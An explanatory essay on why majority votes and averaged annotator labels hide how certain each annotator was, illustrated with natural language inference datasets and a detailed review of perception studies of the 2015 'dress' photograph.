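# Why averaging annotator labels misrepresents individual certainty

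## What do majority votes and averaged labels record?

Data annotation means labeling images, sentences or other items so that a computer program can learn from them or be tested against them. An annotator picks a category for each item, such as "bird" or "no bird", or "toxic" or "not toxic". Many projects give each item to several annotators because any one person may be careless or read it oddly. Someone then has to combine their answers into a form the program can use.

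Datasets usually record the majority vote. If seven of ten annotators mark a comment "toxic", the dataset labels it toxic and omits the other three answers. The result is a hard label, a single category for the item (one person's single answer is also a hard label). In natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, standard benchmarks typically use the majority label from three to five annotators, according to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

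Other projects keep the proportions. A category's vote share is the fraction of annotators who chose it. This is an average. If seven of ten annotators choose "toxic" and three choose "not toxic", counting the votes as 1s and 0s gives a mean of 0.7. Vote shares can then serve as a soft label, which is a set of probabilities over the categories instead of a single category. A soft label can also come from one annotator who spreads probability over several answers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes a method that turns each person's Yes, No and Unsure marks on an image into a soft label for that person, then averages those labels across people. A 70/30 soft label may therefore mean that seven of ten people chose the first category, or that one person gave it a 70% probability.

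Researchers often reduce a vote table further to its entropy, which measures how spread out the votes are. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the vote share of category i. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone agrees, 0.88 bits for a 70/30 split, and 1 bit when two answers split the votes evenly. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) also consider a cruder measure, one minus the largest vote share. This is 0.4 for both a 60/40 split and a 60/20/20 split, whereas their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

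Neither formula takes into account individual certainty, meaning how strongly one annotator favours one answer for one item. That certainty shows in the confidence or probabilities an annotator states, or in whether they give the same answer when asked again. The entropy of votes depends only on which answer each annotator chose.

### When errors cancel

There is still a good case for pooling answers, based on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem applies when one of two options is correct, voters are right or wrong independently of each other, and every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

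Take 11 annotators who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the chance that exactly k are right is C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) counts the ways to choose k people out of 11. For k from 6 to 11 this gives

13.2% + 22.0% + 25.7% + 20.0% + 9.3% + 2.0% ≈ 92%.

Three such annotators would reach 78% and five would reach 84%. A majority of 11 is wrong only if at least six people mislabel the same item, which rarely happens when their mistakes are independent. Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, so a single annotator would be more accurate.

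The theory has often held in practice. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to rate the emotions in news headlines. On average across all the ratings, four workers together agreed with a panel of experts about as well as a single expert did, though for fear even ten workers fell short. In another task, ten workers read each of 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose its meaning. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one passage, by nine votes to one, and there the expert label was wrong because someone had marked the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

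A small panel's majority label can still depend on who happened to be on the panel. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took items from two well-known benchmarks on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label, and had 100 new people label each one. The majority label changed for 25% of the items from one benchmark and 32% from the other. For one item, annotators judged whether it follows that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on "is listening to music". Three of the first five said it definitely does, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neither", the category for statements that are neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect.

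Adding annotators settled the label for that item but not for another. In the second item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and annotators judge whether that person is "falling to safety". The first panel split three to two, and the hundred annotators split 50/50.

### A name for the variation

Cases like the parachute led Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, to propose the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labelling. Computer vision researchers had been writing about human uncertainty and language processing researchers about annotator disagreement, and Plank wanted one term for both literatures. Plank argues that assuming a single true label makes sense when people largely agree on the answer, as with the capital of Italy or whether an image contains a bird, but often doesn't for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.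 Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all be valid. The term excludes slips of attention, which count as errors.

The term is deliberately broad. Plank lists causes including ambiguity in the item, uncertainty in the annotator, genuine disagreement, and items with several correct answers. The term therefore covers both a single annotator who is unsure and two annotators who are each confident but disagree. It works well as a name for what a majority vote discards, but it was not meant to distinguish between these cases.

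### One 60/40 vote, two crowds

Suppose 100 people label a man's hand gesture in a photograph as either friendly or insulting. Sixty choose "friendly" and forty "insulting".

In case A, sixty annotators see a greeting, forty see an insult, and all of them are certain. A well-known possible example of this kind of split is a 2015 photograph of a dress, which some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold.

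In case B nobody is certain. Each of the hundred annotators thinks there is a 60% chance that the gesture is friendly, and so answers "friendly" with 60% probability and "insulting" otherwise. People in experiments often do spread their guesses in proportion to the odds like this. The number of "friendly" answers would usually fall within about five of 60.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own probability for "friendly" | 100% for sixty people, 0% for forty | 60% for everyone |
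| Votes | 60/40 | about 60/40 |
| Majority label | friendly | friendly |
| Average of everyone's own probabilities | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| Entropy of a 60/40 vote | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer if asked again | 100% | 52% |

The fourth row shows that asking annotators for probabilities helps only if their individual answers are kept. Averaging those answers makes the two crowds look alike again and removes the data that the formulas need to separate A from B.

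A vote can be unanimous even when no one is sure. In case B, if all hundred people had ticked the answer they thought more likely, the vote would have been 100 to 0, but they would have been just as unsure.

Suppose a publisher must decide whether to put the photograph on a poster. The label "60% likely to be friendly" describes every viewer's judgment in case B but no viewer's in case A. In case A, about 40% of passers-by will be certain they see an insult, assuming the annotators resemble them, and a sharper print will not change their minds. The publisher needs to know who these people are and whether they live where the poster will hang. In case B, a sharper print or the next frame of the film might bring everyone to the same answer.

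Annotators' votes don't show how certain each person was. One item collected by Nie and colleagues asks which of two events better explains how a hiker called Sadie reached a peak, and the hundred annotators split 58 to 42. The instructions told anyone who felt uncertain to "just choose the best category", so we can't tell which votes were confident and which were guesses. The paper nonetheless treats the entropy of such votes as a measure of human uncertainty. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in an African language, averages three yes-or-no votes per item and presents the result as preserving annotator uncertainty. About 16% of its items average one third or two thirds, but three entirely confident people would produce the same averages if one disagreed with the other two. Mickus and colleagues complain that the literature conflates disagreement, uncertainty and difficulty,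 and these examples support that complaint.

Aggregation loses more than annotators' doubt. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, describe it as many-to-one because different sets of answers can produce the same summary. In their example, three annotators mark the emotions in a passage. In one case, the first marks both fear and anticipation, the second marks only fear, and the third marks "no emotion". In another, two mark only fear and the third marks only anticipation. Fear gets two thirds and anticipation one third in both cases, although one annotator found both emotions in the first case and each annotator chose only one in the second. Averaging ratings on a scale has the same problem. A middling average for sadness can come from readers who all find a passage mildly sad, or from some who find it very sad and others who find it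 not sad at all.

### Three questions put to one number

People use a vote share to estimate at least three different things: how the population splits, how sure a typical person is, and what is true of the object. Much of the confusion comes from mistaking an estimate of one for an estimate of another. The same confusion arises with model outputs. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that some researchers read a model's output of 0.6 as a 60% chance that the model is right, while others read it as the share of people who would pick that label.

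A vote share is best at measuring how a population splits. With 100 annotators drawn at random from the relevant population, a result of 60% is accurate to within about ten percentage points. With five annotators, it is nearly useless. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that, where the data are genuinely uncertain, the spread of labels is itself the ground truth rather than a noisy signal of something else. That seems correct if the aim is to predict how a crowd will answer, and there is then no need to distinguish cases A and B. But the paper also says that models trained on the spread become aligned with "human uncertainty", which does not follow, because in case A no individual is uncertain.

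Votes don't show how sure a typical person is. A 60/40 split could come from a hundred people who are all completely convinced or from a hundred who barely lean either way. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats an annotator's confidence, an annotator's reliability and the disagreement between annotators as separate indicators, and notes that perfectly confident and reliable annotators may still give different labels. Measuring certainty requires either asking people how sure they are or asking them the same question twice. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow the logic of the second method from survey research. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next, while someone else watches none. Only repeated interviews can distinguish the variation in one person's answers from the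 steady difference between two people. Chew and colleagues apply the same reasoning to labels, allowing each annotator a stable truth of their own and temporary lapses from it.

Votes are evidence about the object itself only under some assumption about how votes relate to the truth. Suppose everyone in case B is 60% confident that the man meant to be friendly because his fingers are half hidden in the photograph. By Condorcet's arithmetic, if 100 independent annotators were each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But these annotators are not independent in the way the theorem requires, because they all looked at the same photograph, and if the hidden fingers mislead one viewer, they tend to mislead the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence among the common causes that make votes dependent even when no voter influences another.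 If 60% is the right reading of the photograph, the chance that the man meant to be friendly is 60%, whether 55 or 65 people tick the box.

In case A, who is right depends on what the label describes. If it describes what the man meant by the gesture, he presumably meant one thing or the other, so one group is certain and wrong, and the group sizes are weak evidence of which one. If it describes how the gesture comes across, the sixty and the forty may both be right.

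## What colours did people report for the 2015 dress photograph, and how settled were they?

On 7 February 2015, Cecilia Bleasdale used her phone to photograph a striped dress in an English shop that she planned to wear to her daughter's wedding. When she shared the picture with the couple, her daughter saw white and gold and the fiancé saw blue and black, according to Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other*. A friend of the bride posted the picture on Tumblr later that month, and it spread to Twitter and drew millions of views.

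The dress is blue and black, and people who see it in real life readily agree on that. Its colours are harder to agree on in the photograph, which is overexposed and whose pixels look blue or brown in isolation. Researchers have shown the photograph to thousands of people, and to a few of them twice, so it is a good item for checking whether a split vote came from people who were each sure of what they saw.

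### Two large surveys with opposite majorities

The question that spread online about the dress offered two answers, white and gold or blue and black. In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) wanted to know whether people had split into two groups only because they had two options. They showed the photograph to 1,401 people, 53 in a laboratory and the rest through Mechanical Turk. After looking for at least 15 seconds, each person completed the sentence "This is a picture of a ____ and ____ dress" in their own words.

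Answers still split mainly between blue/black and white/gold. The researchers classed 57% as blue/black, 30% as white/gold, 11% as blue/brown and 2% as something else. The categories look tidy partly because the researchers grouped varied answers together. They counted "white, tan" and "gray, gold" as white/gold, "light blue, gray" as blue/black, and "blue, gold" as blue/brown. Even so, most people used one of the two main descriptions or something close to it, and the same was true among the 313 who said they had never seen the picture before.

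Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, surveyed a much larger group and found the opposite majority. The first online survey, opened in March 2015, drew 8,084 people, and a second drew 5,333 a year later. Wallisch recruited them through tweets and links at the end of popular science articles, including on Slate. Respondents chose from a fixed list the colours they had seen when they first saw the photograph. In the first survey, 59% chose white and gold and 27% chose blue and black. In the second, 56% chose white and gold and 31% chose blue and black. About 1% in each survey said the colours had been switching or ambiguous.

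Sampling error can't explain the gap between the two teams' results, because the margins of error for samples of this size are three percentage points or less. The teams measured different things in different people, and several of those differences could have contributed to the gap.

One is the size of the picture. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed it at 36% of its original size so that it would fit on most screens, while Wallisch's respondents were remembering whatever screen they had first seen it on. In a follow-up experiment, Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that larger versions drew more white/gold answers. They estimated that each extra percentage point of size multiplies the odds of white/gold over blue/black by 1.004. Going from 36% to 150% of the original would then multiply the odds by

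1.004¹¹⁴ ≈ 1.58,

which raises white/gold from about 35% to about 46% of those giving one of the two main answers. In Wallisch's surveys the same share was 69% and 64%, so size explains part of the gap at most. It may explain less than that, because people who got the two largest versions had to scroll down from the top of the dress, where the colours are paler.

Another difference is that Wallisch asked what people saw at first sight, while Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked what they saw now. Most people in Lafer-Sousa and colleagues' smaller study (1,088 of 1,401) already knew the photograph, so their view of it could have changed. Wallisch found that most people who had switched went from white and gold to blue and black, so asking about first sight should produce more white/gold answers. Wallisch also notes that other big online polls, taken just after the picture appeared, had white/gold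 majorities. But this can't fully explain the different results either, since people in the smaller study who were new to the photograph split in much the same way as the rest.

The samples differed too. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues had nearly equal numbers of men and women, while about 64% of the people who gave their sex in Wallisch's first run were women. Women were somewhat more likely to report white/gold in the smaller study, but an imbalance of that size would shift the total by only about one percentage point. Paid online workers and Slate readers who chose to take a survey about the dress may also differ in unknown ways. The published figures don't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

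Smaller studies make the answer less clear. *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* (Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues, 2018) asked 52 young people, students at a Chicago art school and their friends, to name the colours in their own words. *Individual Differences in Colour Perception* (Jeong and Jeong, 2021) asked 90 Korean participants to do the same. *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress’ Colors?* (Karlsson and Allwood, 2016) asked 186 volunteers from a Swedish pool of research participants to choose blue and black or white and gold, or to write in their own answer.

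| Survey | People | Blue/black | White/gold | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 1,401 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Wallisch, first run | 8,084 | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| Wallisch, second run | 5,333 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| Karlsson and Allwood | 186 | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| Jeong and Jeong | 90 | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Feitosa-Santana and colleagues | 52 | 29% | 40% | 31% |

Anyone who needed a hard label for this photograph could get either one from a respectable survey, and in two of the six rows no answer has a majority. Five annotators were too few for the woman with the headphones in the previous section. Thousands of annotators give a precise vote share for the dress, but only for that group of people, that question and that way of showing the picture.

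### How sure was each viewer?

Vision scientists tend to describe viewers of the dress as certain. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, write that observers are "firmly convinced about the colors they see" and that very few can flip from one version to the other. They cite no measurement of conviction. They cite Lafer-Sousa and colleagues for the rarity of flipping, but Lafer-Sousa and colleagues reported that 45% of the people who already knew the image had experienced a switch at some time. The two statements may both be true, because flipping a picture at will is harder than having once seen it change, but 45% is still a large share if each viewer's perception is supposed to be fixed.

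Only about 1% of people in each of Wallisch's runs called the colours ambiguous. This is limited evidence that the rest were certain, because the option described colours that switched rapidly. Someone who saw a steady pale blue but doubted it had no obvious option except "other". Wallisch did let people say they were unsure about the lighting. In the first run, 2,711 of 8,084 people, about a third, could not say whether the dress was in shadow, but nobody knows how many would have said the same about its colours.

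Repeated answers are better evidence of how settled people's reports were. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 of their laboratory participants three to five days later, and 25 gave the same description as before while three had switched.

It helps to compare this with what case B from the previous section would predict, in which every annotator has the same leanings and in effect draws an answer at random each time. If everyone drew from the vote shares of the whole survey, the chance of drawing the same answer twice would be

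0.57² + 0.30² + 0.11² + 0.02² ≈ 0.43,

or about 12 people out of 28. The laboratory group may have split a little differently from the full sample, but it would have to be almost unanimous for chance alone to produce 25. So most of the variation in the dress data comes from lasting differences between people, at least over a few days. With only 28 people the true rate of agreement could lie anywhere from about 73% to 96%.

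A repeated answer doesn't prove that a person was sure. Someone who leans 60% towards white and gold, and always reports the likelier option, will say "white and gold" on both visits. People may also remember their first answer, and 51 of the 53 laboratory participants had seen the picture before the study began, so many may have already settled on an answer. Their colour matches were less consistent than their verbal answers. When they adjusted a colour patch to match parts of the dress, the correlation between the two visits was 0.4 for the bluish regions and 0.6 for the brownish ones. Some of that variation comes from the few people who switched answers, and some may come from the difficulty of using a colour picker.

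The 45% figure is evidence against certainty, but it includes any change before the study, however long ago or brief, so we can't use it to tell how often the picture changed for a typical viewer. Wallisch asked a similar question and found that most people had never switched. The laboratory switching rate of three in 28 over a few days is compatible with both reports, since a small chance of switching each week would add up.

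People can switch between colours without feeling doubt. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues compare the dress to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear to point in either of two directions. Viewers usually see one definite cube at a time. If the dress works the same way for some viewers, a person could be sure one day that it is white and just as sure another day that it is blue. Researchers who asked twice would then classify that person as uncertain, but those who asked for a confidence rating would classify them as certain.

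Some studies also discard part of this evidence as they collect it. When a participant's colours changed during the session, Jeong and Jeong had that person start again and kept only the last result. This is sensible if the aim is to match each percept (what a person experiences seeing) to a point in colour space, but it leaves everyone in their data with exactly one percept, including people whose percept changed.

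A direct question such as "How sure are you of the colours you see?" would settle the matter, but the questionnaire that Lafer-Sousa and colleagues printed in full doesn't include one. It has questions on fabric, lighting, bedtimes and artistic training. On its first page, the researchers told people who were unsure about an answer to take their best guess, much as Nie and colleagues told their annotators to just choose the best category. Neither Wallisch nor Karlsson and Allwood asked for confidence either. The evidence that each viewer was certain is therefore indirect. It is good enough to rule out a crowd of people guessing at random, but it doesn't establish the usual picture of two equally convinced camps.

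### Separate groups or a continuum?

There is also a dispute over whether the camps exist in what people see, or only in the words they use for it.

For *The many colours of 'the dress'*, Gegenfurtner, Bloj and Toscani (2015) sat 15 observers, including two of the three researchers, in a dark room in front of a calibrated screen. Each observer adjusted the colour of a disc until it matched the cloth of the dress, then did the same for the lace. The matches formed a continuous spread, with no sign of two separate clusters. Observers who saw the dress as white and gold chose similar hues for the cloth to those who saw it as blue and black, and the two groups differed mainly in how light they made it. The researchers argued that the real question is whether the dress is light blue or dark blue.

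The numbers they published for each observer show how two colour names can split a continuous range of brightness. Converting the cloth matches to brightness, as a share of the brightest white the screen could show, gives 14% to 28% for the five blue/black observers and 31% to 74% for the ten white/gold observers. The observers at 28% and 31% set the disc to almost the same brightness but gave opposite answers, while the observer at 31% gave the same answer as the one at 74%, who had made the disc more than twice as bright.

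A vote count would record this as five people against ten, with nothing in between. Wallisch concedes the point about the larger surveys, since a short list of answers can make any continuous spread look two-sided. Scientific American reports that Bosco Tjan and colleagues at the University of Southern California saw both patterns in the same students. The students gave two main answers when they named the dress's colours, but when they matched it to colour patches instead, their choices fell at many points along a range of blues and yellows.

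Letting people describe the colours in their own words, as Lafer-Sousa and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this problem. Ordinary colour words already divide the range into a few categories, and by then most people had heard which two were being debated online. People who already knew the photograph used fewer different colour terms than newcomers did.

That is why Lafer-Sousa and colleagues also collected colour matches, which don't depend on names. Participants used an on-screen colour picker to match four points on the dress. The researchers plotted each person's match for a brownish region against their match for the bluish region next to it, and the density of the points had three peaks. When they separately plotted the people who had said white/gold, blue/black and blue/brown, each group was densest at one of the peaks. In a fuller analysis of the same data, Lafer-Sousa and Conway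 (2017), in *#TheDress*, ran clustering algorithms on the matches and concluded that people see the dress in two categories, white/gold and blue/black, with blue/brown as a transitional state.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues controlled the viewing conditions carefully, but they tested only 15 people, too few to rule out clusters in the population or to show a modest dip in the middle. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues had almost a hundred times as many participants, but most used their own uncalibrated screens. However, the three peaks also appeared among the 53 people tested in the laboratory. The two teams disagree about hue as well, with Lafer-Sousa and colleagues finding that the white/gold and blue/black groups differed in both hue and lightness.

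In later studies, Jeong and Jeong found a continuous range of matches. Feitosa-Santana and colleagues also found a continuum, but their matches for the brighter part of the dress formed two nearly distinct clusters as well, with a clear cutoff between people who called it white and people who called it blue. The most plausible reading of the whole record seems to be that percepts lie on a continuum but are more common around a few points, with a fair number of people falling between them.

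The people in between matter for averaged labels because they can be unsure in a way that neither case A nor case B describes. A viewer who sees a very pale blue may have no doubt about the shade and still hesitate over whether to call it "white" or "blue". A low confidence rating from that person would reflect doubt about the word, so a finer set of colour names would help, but a better photograph of the dress might not.

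### Seeing one colour and believing another

Karlsson and Allwood asked whether people believe what they see, a question the big surveys had mostly left out.

The 186 participants looked at the photograph in October 2015, about seven months after it became famous. They first said what colours they saw. On the next page they answered the question "What is the correct answer?", with options that included "there is no correct answer". They could not go back and change their first answer.

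Of the 186, 76 people (41%) said there was no correct answer. Among the 150 who had seen the photograph before, the two questions produced quite different votes:

| Among 150 people who knew the photograph | Blue/black | White/gold | Other | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they perceived | 66 | 66 | 18 | not an option |
| What they took to be correct | 72 | 16 | 8 | 54 |

People split evenly on which colours they saw in the photograph, with 66 seeing blue and black and 66 seeing white and gold. When the same people were asked which answer was correct, 72 chose blue and black and 16 chose white and gold. Most of the change came from people who saw white and gold. Of those 66, 28 believed blue and black was correct, 29 said there was no correct answer, eight thought white and gold was correct, and one chose "other". Only five of the 66 who saw blue and black thought white and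 gold was correct.

None of the 33 people who had never seen the photograph named a correct answer that differed from what they saw. Fourteen said the colours they saw were correct, and 19 said there was no correct answer. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people who had followed the story had learned what colour the real dress was. Karlsson and Allwood also suggest this, though they didn't ask participants what they knew.

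Being certain of the colours you see is therefore different from being certain of the dress's real colours. Someone can clearly see white cloth and gold lace and still be certain that the dress is blue and black. Someone else can see white and gold just as clearly and think the question of its real colour has no answer. Neither person doubts what they see, but their answers to "What colour is the dress?" might depend on whether they take the question to be about the picture, the garment or their own experience.

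Some people who answered "There is no correct answer" may have meant that a bad photograph can't reveal the colour of a dress, and others that colour always depends on the viewer. Karlsson and Allwood treat the response as a belief that the question can't be answered, which seems fair. It would be a mistake to count those 76 people as unsure of what they saw.

The wording of an instruction can separate what people see from what they believe about the real dress. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues told people to fill in "the colors that you see", and asked near the end of the survey whether they knew the colour of the real dress. An instruction that says only "label the colour of the dress" leaves each annotator to choose which of the two to report. The vote share then mixes perceptions with beliefs, and nobody can later work out the proportion of each.

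Percepts and beliefs may also affect each other over time. In *Long-term semantic knowledge predicts changes in color perception*, Green, Conway and Lafer-Sousa (2024) repeated the online experiment in 2023 with 688 new people and compared them with 264 people tested in the days after the photograph appeared. Among those who already knew the image, blue/black reports had risen substantially and white/gold reports had fallen. The researchers attribute this to years of knowing the true colour, which they argue changed what people see. Some people may instead have reported what they knew, and comparing colour names can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a 2015 vote share would no longer be a good estimate of how people who know the photograph describe it now.

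## Why can one image look definitely different to different people?

Vision scientists mostly explain the disagreement over the dress through colour constancy, the ability to see an object's colour as roughly stable when the lighting changes. A white shirt still looks white under a kitchen bulb, although it reflects much yellower light there than outdoors.

### Separating the dress from the lighting

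At each wavelength, the light reaching the eye from a surface equals the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. Many combinations of lighting and surface give the same product, so the visual system can't recover the surface colour from the incoming light alone. It has to assume some lighting and divide that out.

A made-up example shows how this could produce both versions of the dress. Describe any light by one number, the ratio of blue light to yellow light in it. White, grey and black surfaces leave the ratio unchanged, so their own value is 1. Suppose the cloth of the dress sends the eye a ratio of 1.5 and the lace sends 0.7. Dividing by the assumed lighting gives the colour of the surface:

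| Assumed lighting | Cloth | Lace |
|---|---|---|
| Bluish (1.5) | 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.0, white | 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47, gold |
| Yellowish (0.75) | 1.5 / 0.75 = 2.0, blue | 0.7 / 0.75 = 0.93, close to neutral, and dark enough to be black |

The assumed brightness of the light matters too. Someone who thinks the dress is in shadow will see the cloth as paler than someone who thinks it is brightly lit.

Most photographs contain enough clues about the lighting for everyone to make the same assumption about it. In the photograph of the dress, as Wallisch points out, the top suggests daylight and the bottom suggests artificial light. The dress's colours also vary from blue to yellow, much as daylight does, and Witzel and colleagues note that people are especially uncertain about colours along this blue-yellow line. When Gegenfurtner and colleagues shifted all the dress's colours away from that line, observers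 largely agreed again, for example that the cloth was pink.

### A small calculation

We can describe the assumption about lighting as a prior, the probability a viewer's visual system gives to bluish light before taking the image into account. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence:

P(bluish | image) = P(image | bluish) × P(bluish) / [P(image | bluish) × P(bluish) + P(image | yellowish) × P(yellowish)]

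If the image is equally likely under either lighting, the two likelihoods cancel and a viewer's belief about the lighting stays at their prior. Two viewers who start at 80% and 20% for bluish light will therefore still be at 80% and 20% after seeing the photograph.

Now put the dress in a scene that is 20 times as likely under yellowish light. The first viewer's probability for bluish light falls to

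0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 20) ≈ 17%,

and the second viewer's falls to about 1%. Both should now see blue and black. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues tried something like this with 1,127 people. They pasted the dress onto a model in a scene and tinted everything around it, including her skin, to suggest either cool or warm light. Most people reported white and gold in the cool scene and blue and black in the warm one. People's judgments of the lighting also varied more for the original photograph than for either scene.

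### Why the doubt doesn't show

In this calculation the first viewer still has a 20% chance of being wrong about the light, but people simply call the dress white, without adding "probably".

One proposal is that perception settles on a single interpretation of the image and produces the matching colours. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues call a colour percept the visual system's "best guess". Witzel and colleagues add that the visual system makes this guess automatically, so viewers don't know they have assumed anything about the lighting. The photograph also looks like a real scene, and a real dress has one set of colours. On this account, a viewer whose visual system gives white and gold a 55% probability and one whose visual system gives it 95% could both be sure they see white and gold, because neither has access to that probability.

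If perception blended the two interpretations instead, the 80% viewer in the example above would see the cloth as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, a pale blue. The colour-matching studies don't rule this out, since many people's matches fall between the main groups. Those people might be blending the two interpretations, or they might be committing to a lighting of intermediate colour. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggest the second explanation for people who see blue and brown.

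Commitment would make a vote share even harder to interpret. Suppose sixty people give bluish light an 80% chance, forty give it a 20% chance, and everyone reports the colours that go with the likelier lighting. The vote would be 60/40 for white and gold, and it would be the same if the sixty had given bluish light only a 55% chance. Asking people how sure they are of the colours might not help, because they would be rating what they see and not the inference behind it.

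### Do lighting assumptions predict the colours?

Shadows tend to be bluish, so people who think the dress is in shadow should see white and gold more often, and Wallisch found that they did. Beliefs about shadow shifted the share of white/gold reports by about 20 percentage points in the first survey and 40 in the second. The second survey also asked whether the light was natural or artificial, and the answers again correlated with the reported colours in the predicted direction.

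Witzel and colleagues asked 31 people to adjust a disc on a screen until it matched the dress, and later to match the light they thought was reaching the dress. People who chose bluer light tended to choose a less blue color for the dress, with a correlation of −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. When the researchers removed outliers, the correlation strengthened to −0.72, or about half the variation. They prefer the larger figure because they suspect some participants matched the light in the background by mistake. That is plausible, since people found the task hard, but it is a guess, so the smaller figure is safer.

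In *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017) used a more natural task, asking people to adjust a ball placed in the photograph until it looked like a white ball in that scene. People who saw a white dress tended to make the ball bluer when it was in the foreground, as expected if they thought bluish light was falling there. In a questionnaire study, *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, Martinovic (2019) found that white/gold viewers were more likely to report light coming from behind the dress than from the side.

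All of these results are correlations, so the colors people see could be shaping their beliefs about the light, rather than the other way around. Someone who sees a white dress and is then asked about the light might reason that the dress must be in shadow, since the picture looks bluish. A better test is to change the lighting cues before people judge the dress. Tinting the scenes did this, but Witzel and colleagues object that any object looks yellower against a blue surround, whatever people assume about the light.

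They therefore made two scenes in which the contrast with the immediate surroundings worked against the lighting. In one, a woman wearing the dress stood in shadow with a sunset behind her. In the other, she stood in full sun in front of a dark cave. When people looked at the original photograph, those who had just seen the shadow scene were more likely to see white and gold. The correlation between the scene and the colours they reported was 0.52. But only 20 people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that one group may have contained more white/gold viewers by chance.

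### The first look

The way people first see the picture may strongly affect which colours they see in it later. Drissi Daoudi, Doerig and colleagues (2017), in *The role of one-shot learning in #TheDress*, went to Georgia, in the Caucasus, to find people who had never seen the picture. They covered the background and most of the dress, leaving a narrow strip visible. With black covers, 82% of the newcomers saw white and gold, while with white covers, 86% saw blue and black. When the researchers removed the covers, most people kept seeing the same colours.

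These are large effects in small groups. The paper gives 19 and 16 newcomers for the two conditions, but its percentages and test statistic fit 14 of 17 and 12 of 14, so four people seem to be missing from the calculation. The researchers also asked the second question within minutes, when people could easily repeat their first answer. Even so, the covers determined which of the two ways most people saw the image, so any lasting differences between people were too weak to override a change in the surroundings.

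The researchers call this one-shot learning, meaning that a single exposure fixes how someone sees the picture later. It would explain why each person keeps seeing the same colours, without requiring a lifelong difference between viewers. It doesn't explain why people whose first view is of the whole photograph see different colours. The team tested whether this depended on where people looked first. They expected people who started at a bright spot to report blue and black more often, but 83% of them saw white and gold, compared with 67% of those who started in a dark corner. The difference was the opposite of what the team expected and could have been due to chance.

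### Where might the assumptions come from?

Wallisch proposes that people learn their priors from the light they live in. Early risers get more bluish daylight and night owls get more yellowish lamplight, so early risers should see white and gold more often. They did in both surveys, and the effect grew with how strongly people identified as one type or the other. Night owls were also more likely to think the light in the photograph was artificial. But Wallisch calls the effect subtle in Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw “The Dress” Differently* (2017), and says it takes thousands of observers to establish.

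Smaller studies have found weaker evidence of a link between sleep habits and perceived colour, as one would expect if the effect is small. Feitosa-Santana and colleagues found no association between sleep type and the colours their 52 participants reported. *What #theDress reveals about the role of illumination priors in color perception and color constancy* (Aston and Hurlbert, 2017) reports moderate correlations in the predicted direction, with morning types choosing bluer matches for the lighting, but these were significant only at the 10% level. Sleep habits would therefore be a poor guide to what a particular person sees.

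A more serious problem is that a lifelong expectation of bluish light should affect more than this one photograph. Witzel and colleagues asked participants to adjust a plain disc until it looked grey. Someone who generally expects bluish light should choose a bluer grey and be more likely to see the dress as white, but the correlation between the two was −0.02. A related paper, *The dress and individual differences in the perception of surface properties* (2017), also found evidence against a single perceptual strategy that would cover other judgments about lighting and surfaces.

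There is fairly good evidence that people make different assumptions about the lighting in this picture, but much weaker evidence that those assumptions reflect a general trait. The 80% and 20% in the calculation are best read as starting points for the photograph of the dress, since the same person might start at a different percentage for another photograph.

Differences in the eye may contribute. Rabin, Houser and colleagues (2016), in *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, measured macular pigment, a yellow pigment in the retina that absorbs blue light. Its density averaged 0.49 in 17 people who saw white and gold and 0.41 in 19 who saw blue and black. The groups overlapped a lot. If density follows a bell curve in both groups, a random white/gold viewer would have denser pigment than a random blue/black viewer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. Rabin and colleagues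 say their results don't fully explain the split.

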